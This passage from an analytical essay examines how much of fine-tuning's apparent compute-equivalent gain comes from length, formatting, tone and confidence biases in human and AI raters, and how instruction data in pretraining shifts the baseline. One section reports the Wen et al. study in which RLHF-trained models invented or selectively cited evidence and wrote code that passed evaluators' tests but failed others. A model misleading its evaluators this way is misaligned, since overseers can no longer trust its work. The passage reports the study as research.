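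where $\sigma$ is the function that turns a score into a probability. The $\theta$ terms stand for the quality of the two models, the middle term for the difference in length, and the last for how hard the instruction is for each model. The function tanh levels off, so a difference of a thousand words counts for little more than one of several hundred. Setting the length term to zero gives an estimate of the win rate if both models had written equally long answers.

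Before the correction, GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. After the correction, its win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%.

Removing the effect of length also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, where people vote, from 0.94 to 0.98. If people liked length as much as the AI judge does, this should have lowered the correlation. Human raters therefore seem to reward length less than AI judges do, although the improvement is based on 38 models and is not quite statistically significant by the conventional standard. Results that depend on an AI judge, including the win rates of Singhal and colleagues, may therefore overstate how much people reward length. *Style Outweighs Substance* finds that AI judges' preferences do not correlate with more concrete measures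 of alignment.

### From a win rate to a multiple of compute

Chatbot Arena converts votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, on the scale used for Elo ratings in chess. As *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) explains, voters choose a model rated $R_a$ over one rated $R_b$ with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_b-R_a)/400}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad R_a-R_b=400\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

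A win rate of 64% is a lead of 100 points. To turn points into compute, one needs to know how fast ratings rise with training. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fits a straight line, $\text{Elo}=a+d\log_{10}C$, to agents trained by reinforcement learning. If language models follow a line of the same form, a gain of $\Delta R$ points is worth

$$\text{CEG}=10^{\Delta R/d}$$

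where $d$ is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds.

Estimates of $d$ for chat models are rough. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-3.5 was rated 1,224 and a later version of GPT-4 was rated 1,314, a gap of 90 points. On AlpacaEval, the win rates of GPT-3.5 Turbo and the June 2023 GPT-4 imply a gap of 107 points. Davidson and colleagues use a common estimate that GPT-4 took about ten times as much compute as GPT-3.5. With that estimate, the two gaps suggest that $d$ is about 100, although GPT-4's better tuning may account for some of the difference.

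We can use that value to calculate how much a request for more detail appears to be worth. The figures below are converted from the win rates Dubois and colleagues published, both with and without their correction for length.

| Model asked for more detail | Win rate, normal and detailed | Apparent compute multiple | Corrected win rate, normal and detailed | Multiple after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
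| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.0% and 64.3% | 10.5 | 50.0% and 51.6% | 1.3 |
| Claude 2.1 | 15.7% and 24.4% | 9.0 | 25.3% and 30.3% | 2.7 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 15.8% and 23.2% | 6.7 | 30.2% and 33.8% | 1.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 18.3% and 24.6% | 4.5 | 23.7% and 23.2% | 0.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2% and 12.8% | 4.4 | 19.3% and 22.0% | 1.9 |

Adding one sentence to the prompt that asks for detail appears to help as much as a four- to tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though it involves no training. The correction removes most of this apparent gain. The rest may not be bias, since asking for detail can produce a better answer.

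The same arithmetic can reverse a comparison between two models. Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM, an open model tuned on preferences, had a raw win rate of 33.2%, compared with 15.8% for the June 2023 GPT-4. That 169-point lead would correspond to about 49 times GPT-4's training compute, which is absurd for a small open model. Its answers were more than twice as long as GPT-4's. With length controlled, it scores 29.7% and GPT-4 scores 30.2%.

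All these multiples depend on $d$, the number of points that tenfold compute adds, which should be measured on base models when calculating a compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 43 points is worth a factor of 2.7 in compute if $d$ is 100, and a factor of 54 if $d$ is 25. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Anthropic's contractors compared base models given a prompt that asked them to be helpful, honest and harmless. Ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of model size from 197 million to 13 billion parameters, but changed little between 13 and 52 billion. Where ratings no longer rise with model size, no finite increase in compute can match even a slight advantage in style.

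### Style on Chatbot Arena

In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the group that ran Chatbot Arena, estimated how much length and formatting influence human voters by adding both to its Bradley-Terry regression. It measured the length difference as a share of the two answers' combined length, because 20 extra tokens matter more in a short answer than in a long one, and then put all the features on a common scale. One unit of extra length on that scale raised the log-odds of winning by 0.249, which is 43 points, or a 56% win rate against an otherwise equal model. Headers, lists and bold text had much smaller effects, about 13 points together. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, their combined effect rose to 37 points, so voters were partly rewarding formatted answers for being longer.

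Controlling for these features changed some models' ranks substantially. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top two places did not change. Across the 20 models for which LMSYS gives both ranks, the rank correlation works out to about 0.76, so most of the order remained.

Raters also favor a positive tone. *Sentiment Control*, a later analysis from Arena, used a language model to classify the tone of each response. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time, a lead of 100 points, which the conversion above would equate with a tenfold increase in compute. This figure doesn't hold answer quality constant, and better models may use a more positive tone. Positive tone still helped in the full regression, which also adjusts for length, formatting and emojis. These adjustments lowered the ranks of Grok-3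 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, two models known for a lively style.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Maverick in April 2025. Its announcement, quoted by thezvi, advertised an Arena rating of 1417, near the top of the leaderboard, for "an experimental chat version". The version that developers downloaded was different, and it ranked 32nd when the Arena added it, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

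A few days before that ranking appeared, the organisers had published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes that version's answers as longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. The organisers said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not forbid entering such a model. On leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

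If both versions came from the same base model, as the shared name suggests, the whole gap between them came from tuning. A compute multiple based on the Arena ratings would then be much larger for one version than for the other, even though their pretraining was identical. It is unclear how much of the gap was due to style, because the experimental version may also have answered some questions better, and nobody has published a full set of benchmark scores for it.

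Choosing the best of several privately tested versions probably inflated the rating as well. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private Meta models on the Arena before the Llama 4 release. Its researchers, most of them from the AI company Cohere, also entered two identical copies of one model, which got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069. The 17-point gap is within the margin of error, but publishing only the better result would look like a 1.5-fold increase in compute. Two different versions of another model were 38 points apart, equivalent to a factor of 2.4. The effect of testing many versions is unclear, because the paper gives the simulated gain as about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 from twenty in another.

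The same researchers tested the effect of deliberately tuning a model for the Arena. They tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model three times, using the same number of training steps but a larger share of Arena conversations each time. They then used GPT-4o to compare the results with Meta's Llama 3.1 on a set of hard Arena prompts.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena prompts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
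| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is 204 points. If tenfold compute is worth 100 points on these prompts too, changing only the tuning data had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 110, while the academic exam score fell slightly. The researchers regard this result as overfitting, but the model may instead have learned to handle the kind of request Arena users make, which MMLU does not test. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the judge was an AI model and the researchers did not report a length-controlled result.

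### Confidence and the errors raters miss

Controlling for length and formatting doesn't remove any advantage a response gets from sounding confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, examined this with summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from several tuned models. One group of crowd workers rated the overall quality of 900 texts from 1 to 5. Another group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, such as repetition or a false statement. Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and much more than factual errors or misrepresentations of the material in the prompt.

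For a further 1,500 texts, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or assertively, and checked a sample of the results themselves. The crowd workers missed factual errors in all the types of text, but missed more in assertive ones. They thought cautious texts contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, partly because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with perceived quality. This may be partly because good answers sound confident, but that cannot explain the missed errors.

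Training on such judgements could teach a model to sound right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by distinguishing whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time thinks it is, and the reward used in training. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote a program. They recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. They paid more for correct verdicts.

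| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% |
| Questions, reward model from judgements on the same task | +6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% |

RLHF barely changed correctness in any of the three models. Its CEG over the supervised model would be about 1 if measured by correctness but above 1 if measured by approval, as long as larger models earn more approval. After RLHF, the question-answering models gave selective or invented evidence for wrong answers, and the programming model wrote less readable code that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed others.

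This is the clearest evidence that approval can rise without correctness, but the tasks were hard to check. Readers had three minutes for 5,000 tokens, which is too little time to read them carefully, and they were wrong about 40% of the time even before RLHF. A request to rewrite an email leaves much less room for a hidden error. For the programming task, Wen and colleagues did not use human feedback as the reward. They used one designed to imitate the short tests that people write, and it agreed with the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators agreed with one another.

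### How much of the gain survives

Defenders of preference ratings reply that people want more than correctness. A clear answer in the requested format is more useful than a muddled one with the same facts. Hosking and colleagues' finding that refusals lowered ratings more than any other error supports this view, since a model that declines a reasonable request has failed its user even if it could have answered correctly. Controls for style can also remove something users asked for. Arena found that very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users type requests such as "Roast me", which call for a rude reply. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their correction assumes people want to compare answers of equal length. LMSYS warns that length may correlate with quality, for example when an answer to a reasoning problem shows its steps.

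Roughly two thirds of InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 would remain without the effect of style. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 with a good prompt 71% of the time, a lead of 156 points. If InstructGPT's answers had a full unit's advantage in length and in each kind of formatting, and OpenAI's labelers cared about these as much as Arena voters did two years later, style would account for 56 points. The remaining 100 points are equivalent to a win rate of 64%. In OpenAI's earlier summarisation study, length similarly explained about a third of the lead that human feedback gave its models. Singhal and colleagues report that a smaller share remains, 2% to 53%, but they measured reward-model scores, which seem to respond to length more than people do.

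Because the multiple is an exponential function of the points, a moderate loss in points is a large loss in compute. If a share $s$ of the rating gain survives and $d$ stays the same, then

$$\text{CEG}_{\text{controlled}}=\text{CEG}^{\,s}$$

| Share of rating gain that survives | What remains of a hundredfold multiple |
|---|---|
| Two thirds | 22 |
| Half | 10 |
| A quarter | 3.2 |

For human ratings of ordinary requests, a reasonable estimate is that half to two thirds of the gain remains on a log scale, which reduces a hundredfold gain to between 10-fold and 22-fold. The remaining gain includes any reward for confidence, along with real improvements in relevance and in following instructions. The share that comes from more correct answers is smaller, and it was close to zero on the tasks Wen and colleagues chose.

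## Whether today's base models are a fair baseline

Most of the largest multiples come from comparisons with GPT-3, which OpenAI pretrained mainly on web pages and books. Many developers now include instructions and good responses in pretraining data, so a current base model has already had some of the training that counted as tuning in 2022. Repeating the old comparison with a current base model would measure only what further tuning adds.

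The practice became visible in late 2023. *Training on the Test Task* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) reports that the developers of Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo added instruction data to pretraining, and that StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their text to look more like question answering. Benchmarks influenced Llama 3 and Gemma less directly. Their developers used benchmark scores to choose between mixtures of pretraining data.

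Ai2 is unusually open about how it trains its models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters that Ai2 trained on more than 5 trillion tokens of ordinary text and then on another 100 billion selected tokens. Ai2 calls these base models, although it deliberately included instructions and "thinking traces" (texts that work through a problem before giving the answer) in the second set to prepare them for tuning.

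### How pretraining can absorb the gain from tuning

Gamayun, a small multilingual model focused on Russian, shows how much difference this can make. Its developers' paper, *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (Podolskiy, Molokov and colleagues, 2025), compares base and tuned versions of several models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. Every prompt contained five solved examples, and guessing would score 25%.

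| Model | Pretraining tokens | Base | Tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 2 trillion | 23.0% | 39.8% | +16.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9 trillion | 31.2% | 45.6% | +14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 18 trillion | 60.0% | 59.7% | −0.3 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 11 trillion | 50.1% | 49.2% | −0.9 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 4 trillion | 42.6% | 41.2% | −1.4 |
| Gamayun 1.5B, before instructions in pretraining | 2.6 trillion | 29.0% | | |
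| Gamayun 1.5B, final | 2.6 trillion | 43.9% | 46.4% | +2.5 |

Gamayun's base model gained 14.9 points after the developers added instructions to its pretraining data, about as much as Llama 3.2 gained from tuning. The finished Gamayun is 17.4 points ahead of the earlier base model but only 2.5 ahead of the later one. A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) for the same tuned model would therefore be large if measured from the earlier base model and close to 1 if measured from the later one. The instructions may not account for all of the 14.9 points, because the developers also raised the share of mathematics and general knowledge late in pretraining.

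Whether tuning helps a base model probably depends more on what its training text contains than on how much text there is. Podolskiy and colleagues think that models trained on more than 10 trillion tokens pick up the multiple-choice format on their own, which leaves tuning nothing to add. But OLMo 2, trained on only 4 trillion tokens, gained nothing from tuning, while Llama 3.2, trained on 9 trillion, gained a lot. Ai2, which develops OLMo, had been adding instructions to the training text since Olmo 1.7.

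There is good evidence that the weaker base models had the knowledge but could not yet handle the multiple-choice format. MMLU can also be scored by checking which answer text the model assigns the highest probability, without asking it to pick a letter. Scored this way, SmolLM2 plateaued early in pretraining, but it needed 6 trillion tokens to beat guessing when it had to pick a letter. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) shows a similar delay within one training run. The model could complete factual sentences after 70,000 steps but needed 99,000 to answer multiple-choice questions, and it could judge whether a statement was true only in the last stage of pretraining.

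### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use the phrase "training on the test task" for any training that draws on knowledge of how a test works, such as practising multiple-choice questions. They consider this acceptable or at least unavoidable, unlike training on the test's own questions, which is cheating.

To measure its effect, they collected 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters and fitted this formula to their scores:

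$$A=\alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is pretraining compute and $r$ is the score from guessing. Scores start to rise above guessing when $\log C$ reaches $c_e$, and then rise with slope $\alpha$. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. The lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark.

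The researchers then trained every model on the same practice questions before testing it again, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead disappeared on both benchmarks because the older models gained far more from this training. As a check, the researchers took only older models and trained half of them on the practice questions. This produced a gap much like the one between old and new models, and training both halves further closed it.

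The newer models also did not seem to have more knowledge than older models trained with the same compute. When the researchers scored MMLU by the probability each model gave to the answer text, the newer models' lead disappeared, even without extra training. On ARC and HellaSwag, which are normally scored this way, the newer models had no lead until the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice.

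These results also allow a rough estimate of what practice is worth in compute. The older base models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about 10²² operations. After 64,000 practice questions, that point had moved down to about 6 × 10²⁰. If the slope above it stays the same, the gain is

$$\frac{10^{22}}{6\times10^{20}}\approx17$$

The practice took about 19 million tokens, or 0.006% of the 300 billion used to pretrain Pythia, one of the older families. In 2022 all of this gain would have counted towards tuning. If a developer puts the same questions into pretraining, the gain counts towards the base model instead, and the measured CEG of tuning falls even though the finished model may be no different.

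After equal practice, the newer models' lead shrank by only 19% on MMLU-Pro and 33% on the hardest MATH problems. The practice questions were a poorer match for these tests, since most had four options and MMLU-Pro questions have ten. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the remaining lead was no longer statistically significant.

A follow-up paper, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025), recommends making equal practice a default part of benchmarking. A CEG measured this way would show what tuning adds beyond familiarity with a kind of question. A company deciding whether to tune at all would need a different comparison, because the practice is itself a form of tuning.

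### Tuned models that recall fewer facts

Tuning lowers some current models' scores even on plain factual questions. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, found this while preparing for a contest in which models had to recall facts. They asked four pairs of models for the areas of 100 places, sampled 8 to 12 answers for each wording of the question, and counted the most common answer as correct if it was within 5% of the true figure.

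| Model | Base | Tuned, asked in a chat | Tuned, given the base model's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 88% | 59% | 58% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 72% | 37% | 32% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 72% | 64% | 64% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 71% | 63% | 66% |

The Gemma 3 base model with 12 billion parameters beat the tuned version with 27 billion. If the smaller model saw no more pretraining text than the larger one, the CEG of tuning on this test is below 12/27, or 0.44. This bound is uncertain because the test has only 100 questions, which makes the 13-point difference between the two models about two standard errors. Tuning lowered the larger model's own score by 29 points, or about five standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance.

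The last column of the table is the main check on whether prompting explains the tuned models' lower scores. A base model does best when given a few completed sentences followed by an unfinished one, such as "The total area of Vygozero is". Giving the tuned models the same text did not restore their scores. Khalil and Mourad also built a more elaborate system for the tuned models, with solved examples, varied hints and a separate yes-or-no check of each candidate answer. Across all six kinds of fact in the contest, the tuned 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 0.568 with this system. Its base version scored 0.684 with simple completions, and the 12-billion-parameter base model scored 0.602.

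When Khalil and Mourad tested base and tuned weights with the same procedure, the tuned version of both Gemma 3 models scored 0.085 lower. That difference would put the tuned 27-billion-parameter model at about 0.60, about the same as the base model less than half its size. The CEG on the contest would then be close to 0.44, under the same assumption about pretraining text.

The loss depended heavily on the tuning run. By the same measure, Mistral-Nemo lost 0.016 and Gemma 2 lost nothing. Four pairs are too few to say which result is typical. Khalil and Mourad also chose each model's best wording on the same 100 questions they used for scoring, which makes all the percentages in the table somewhat too high.

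They conclude that the tuned Gemma 3 "forgot" facts, because its samples included the right area at least once for only 69% of places, compared with 95% for the base model. The evidence doesn't establish this, since an answer missing from a dozen samples may still come out with another prompt or a little more training. The result does show that the facts had become harder to retrieve, which is what matters to a user.

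Tuning does less harm to other kinds of knowledge. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether models know how characteristics are distributed in a population. In all six pairs of base and tuned models, including the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the tuned model did at least as well overall. Gemma 3 and DeepSeek were the families in which tuning sometimes lowered the score on individual tasks.

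### When the tuned model needs the examples

In the comparisons from 2021 and 2022, solved examples in the prompt mostly helped the base model catch up. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, found that on GSM8K they helped the tuned model catch up instead. Without examples, the tuned Llama 3 70B scored almost 33 points below its base version. With eight examples, it scored 91.5% and the base version scored 95.4%. Since the tuned model could solve most of the problems when given examples, most of the 33-point gap probably reflects how it responded to a prompt without them, not a loss of mathematical ability.

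Their procedure suits base models because they counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right, which rewards variety more than reliability. They also started each of the base models' attempts with a different token, but used ordinary random sampling for the tuned models.

On MedCalc, a benchmark of clinical calculations, the base model outscored its tuned version in six of eight pairs. Two of those six results look doubtful, because the base versions of SmolLM 3B and Llama 3 3B, which come from different developers, have identical scores in six of the seven categories. Someone probably copied a row by mistake. These two pairs also show the largest losses from tuning.

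The CEG can be estimated from the Qwen3 results if all model sizes were trained on the same amount of text. The base models with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters scored 42.7%, 52.1% and 70.1%, and their tuned versions scored 30.4%, 56.8% and 60.2%. Interpolating between the base scores gives a CEG of 1.2 at 8 billion parameters and 0.7 at 14 billion. At 0.6 billion, where tuning lowered the score by 12 points, extrapolating from the two smaller base models gives about 0.03. That is a large loss, but the figure is very rough because it lies far outside the measured range. The CEGs of the two larger models are close enough to 1 that the testing method could explain the difference. On MATH-500, for example, the tuned 14-billion-parameter model trailed its base version by 10.8 points with one automatic grader and by 0.8 with another.

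Using the same prompt for every model does not make a comparison fair. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 base model scored 74.5% under a fixed prompt, while the 72-billion-parameter one scored only 54.0%. Fitting a curve to those scores would make more pretraining look harmful. In the same paper, putting the question in the chat format raised a tuned Llama model's score from 33.5% to 80.5% on one set of multiple-choice questions.

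How base and tuned models compare also depends on the task. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) compares base and tuned Qwen3 models on two small grammatical tasks. The base models were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an", a task that resembles ordinary text. The tuned models were much better at choosing between "is" and "are" when the choice depended on a sum, and tuning data contains a lot of arithmetic.

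### A new estimate from the Olmo models

Ai2's models are a good basis for an up-to-date estimate because the institute publishes its data and scores. Ettinger and colleagues give results for the base versions of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 at 7 and 32 billion parameters. They also give results for two tuned 32-billion-parameter models. OLMo 2 Instruct answers directly, while Olmo 3.1 Think went through long reinforcement learning on reasoning and writes out its thinking before answering.

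Ettinger and colleagues did not calculate a CEG, so the estimates below rest on several assumptions:

- Scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, including beyond the larger base model.
- The smaller Olmo 3 took 2.6 × 10²³ operations, the figure in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), and the larger one took 1.1 × 10²⁴ by the usual rule. The two OLMo 2 models saw equal amounts of text.
- The base score on MMLU is the plain average of its four groups of subjects.
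- Scores for base and tuned models are comparable, although Ai2 uses a different set of tests and prompts for each.

The last assumption is the weakest, because some of the measured gain may come from the change of prompt, and because on MMLU the base models only pick an option while Olmo 3.1 Think reasons at length.

| Tuned model | Test | Base, 7 / 32 billion | Tuned, 32 billion | CEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
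| OLMo 2 Instruct | MMLU (knowledge) | 64.9 / 76.1 | 77.1 | 1.1 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | BBH (reasoning) | 49.6 / 64.6 | 65.6 | 1.1 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | MATH | 19.1 / 31.0 | 49.2 | 10 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think | MMLU (knowledge) | 67.6 / 77.1 | 86.4 | 4 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think | BBH (reasoning) | 63.5 / 77.6 | 88.6 | 3 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think | MATH | 40.0 / 43.8 | 96.2 | No usable figure |

Conventional tuning was worth almost nothing on knowledge and general reasoning, but about a tenfold increase in training compute on mathematics. If the larger OLMo 2 was trained on 50% more text than the smaller one, the figure for mathematics rises to 19 and the others barely change. Reasoning training was worth a factor of 3 or 4 on knowledge and general reasoning. Part of that gain comes from extra computation when the model answers, and the CEG does not count that computation.

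The last row shows how instruction data in pretraining can distort the CEG. The two Olmo 3 base models differ by only 3.8 points on MATH, perhaps because both were trained on mathematics problems in the last part of pretraining. Extending the line through their scores to 96.2% gives a CEG of about 400 million. With the steeper slope of the OLMo 2 models, the same improvement gives a CEG of about 800. The improvement is real and very large, but neither CEG is a valid measure of it.

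On BBH, changes to pretraining between the two generations were worth about as much as this reasoning training. The larger base model's score rose from 64.6 to 77.6, a gain that would have taken nearly four times the compute on OLMo 2's curve. The untuned Olmo 3 beats the tuned OLMo 2 of the same size by 12 points. Instructions are only one of the things Ai2 changed, so the whole gain can't be attributed to them.

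Instruction following is harder to estimate because researchers seldom test base models on it. The usual benchmark, IFEval, checks whether a response obeys requirements such as a minimum length. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues left it out of their study because their models were base models. Ai2's tests for base models do not include it either.

Comparing Olmo 3.1 Think with Qwen 3 still gives a rough lower bound on Olmo's CEG. Olmo 3.1 Think scores 93.8 on IFEval. The tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 scores 86.5, although it used about six times as much compute, judging by its 36 trillion pretraining tokens. If the untuned Qwen 3 follows instructions no better than the tuned one, the CEG for Olmo 3.1 Think is above 6. However, the two models come from different families, and nobody outside Alibaba can check the assumption because the company has not released that base model. The bound is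 still consistent with the CEG of at least 9 that Llama 3 showed on MT-Bench against a well-prompted base model.

### The rising cost of tuning

The old claim also depended on tuning taking little compute compared with pretraining. InstructGPT's tuning took less than 2% of GPT-3's pretraining compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), until reasoning training spread in late 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it.

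Reasoning training gave developers a reason to use more compute after pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that a model with such training needs roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute to reach the same performance, though the data are limited and the saving varies between benchmarks. It also estimates that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. This raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%. In 2025 developers were increasing the compute for reasoning training about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. Epoch AI expected the faster growth to last little more than another year, because tuning would by then make up much of the total training compute.

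Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took about 43,000 GPU-days, calculated from the running times and GPU counts that Ettinger and colleagues report. After the first release, Ai2 continued the reinforcement learning for 21 days on 224 GPUs to produce Olmo 3.1 Think. This added 4,700 GPU-days, or 11% of pretraining, not counting any of the earlier tuning. The share of operations is probably lower, because GPUs run less efficiently when a model is generating text than in pretraining. However, Ai2 also had to repeat several stages of tuning to find good settings, which added to the compute used in development.

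Tuning Olmo 3.1 Think took 11% as much compute as pretraining it. Counting that compute lowers the factor of 4 on MMLU to 4/1.11, or 3.6, so tuning still helped far more than the same amount of extra pretraining would have. If tuning takes as much compute as pretraining, its CEG must be above 2 to do better than doubling the pretraining. With a CEG of only 1.1, as for OLMo 2 on knowledge, tuning does worse on that test than extra pretraining once it takes more than 10% of the pretraining compute.
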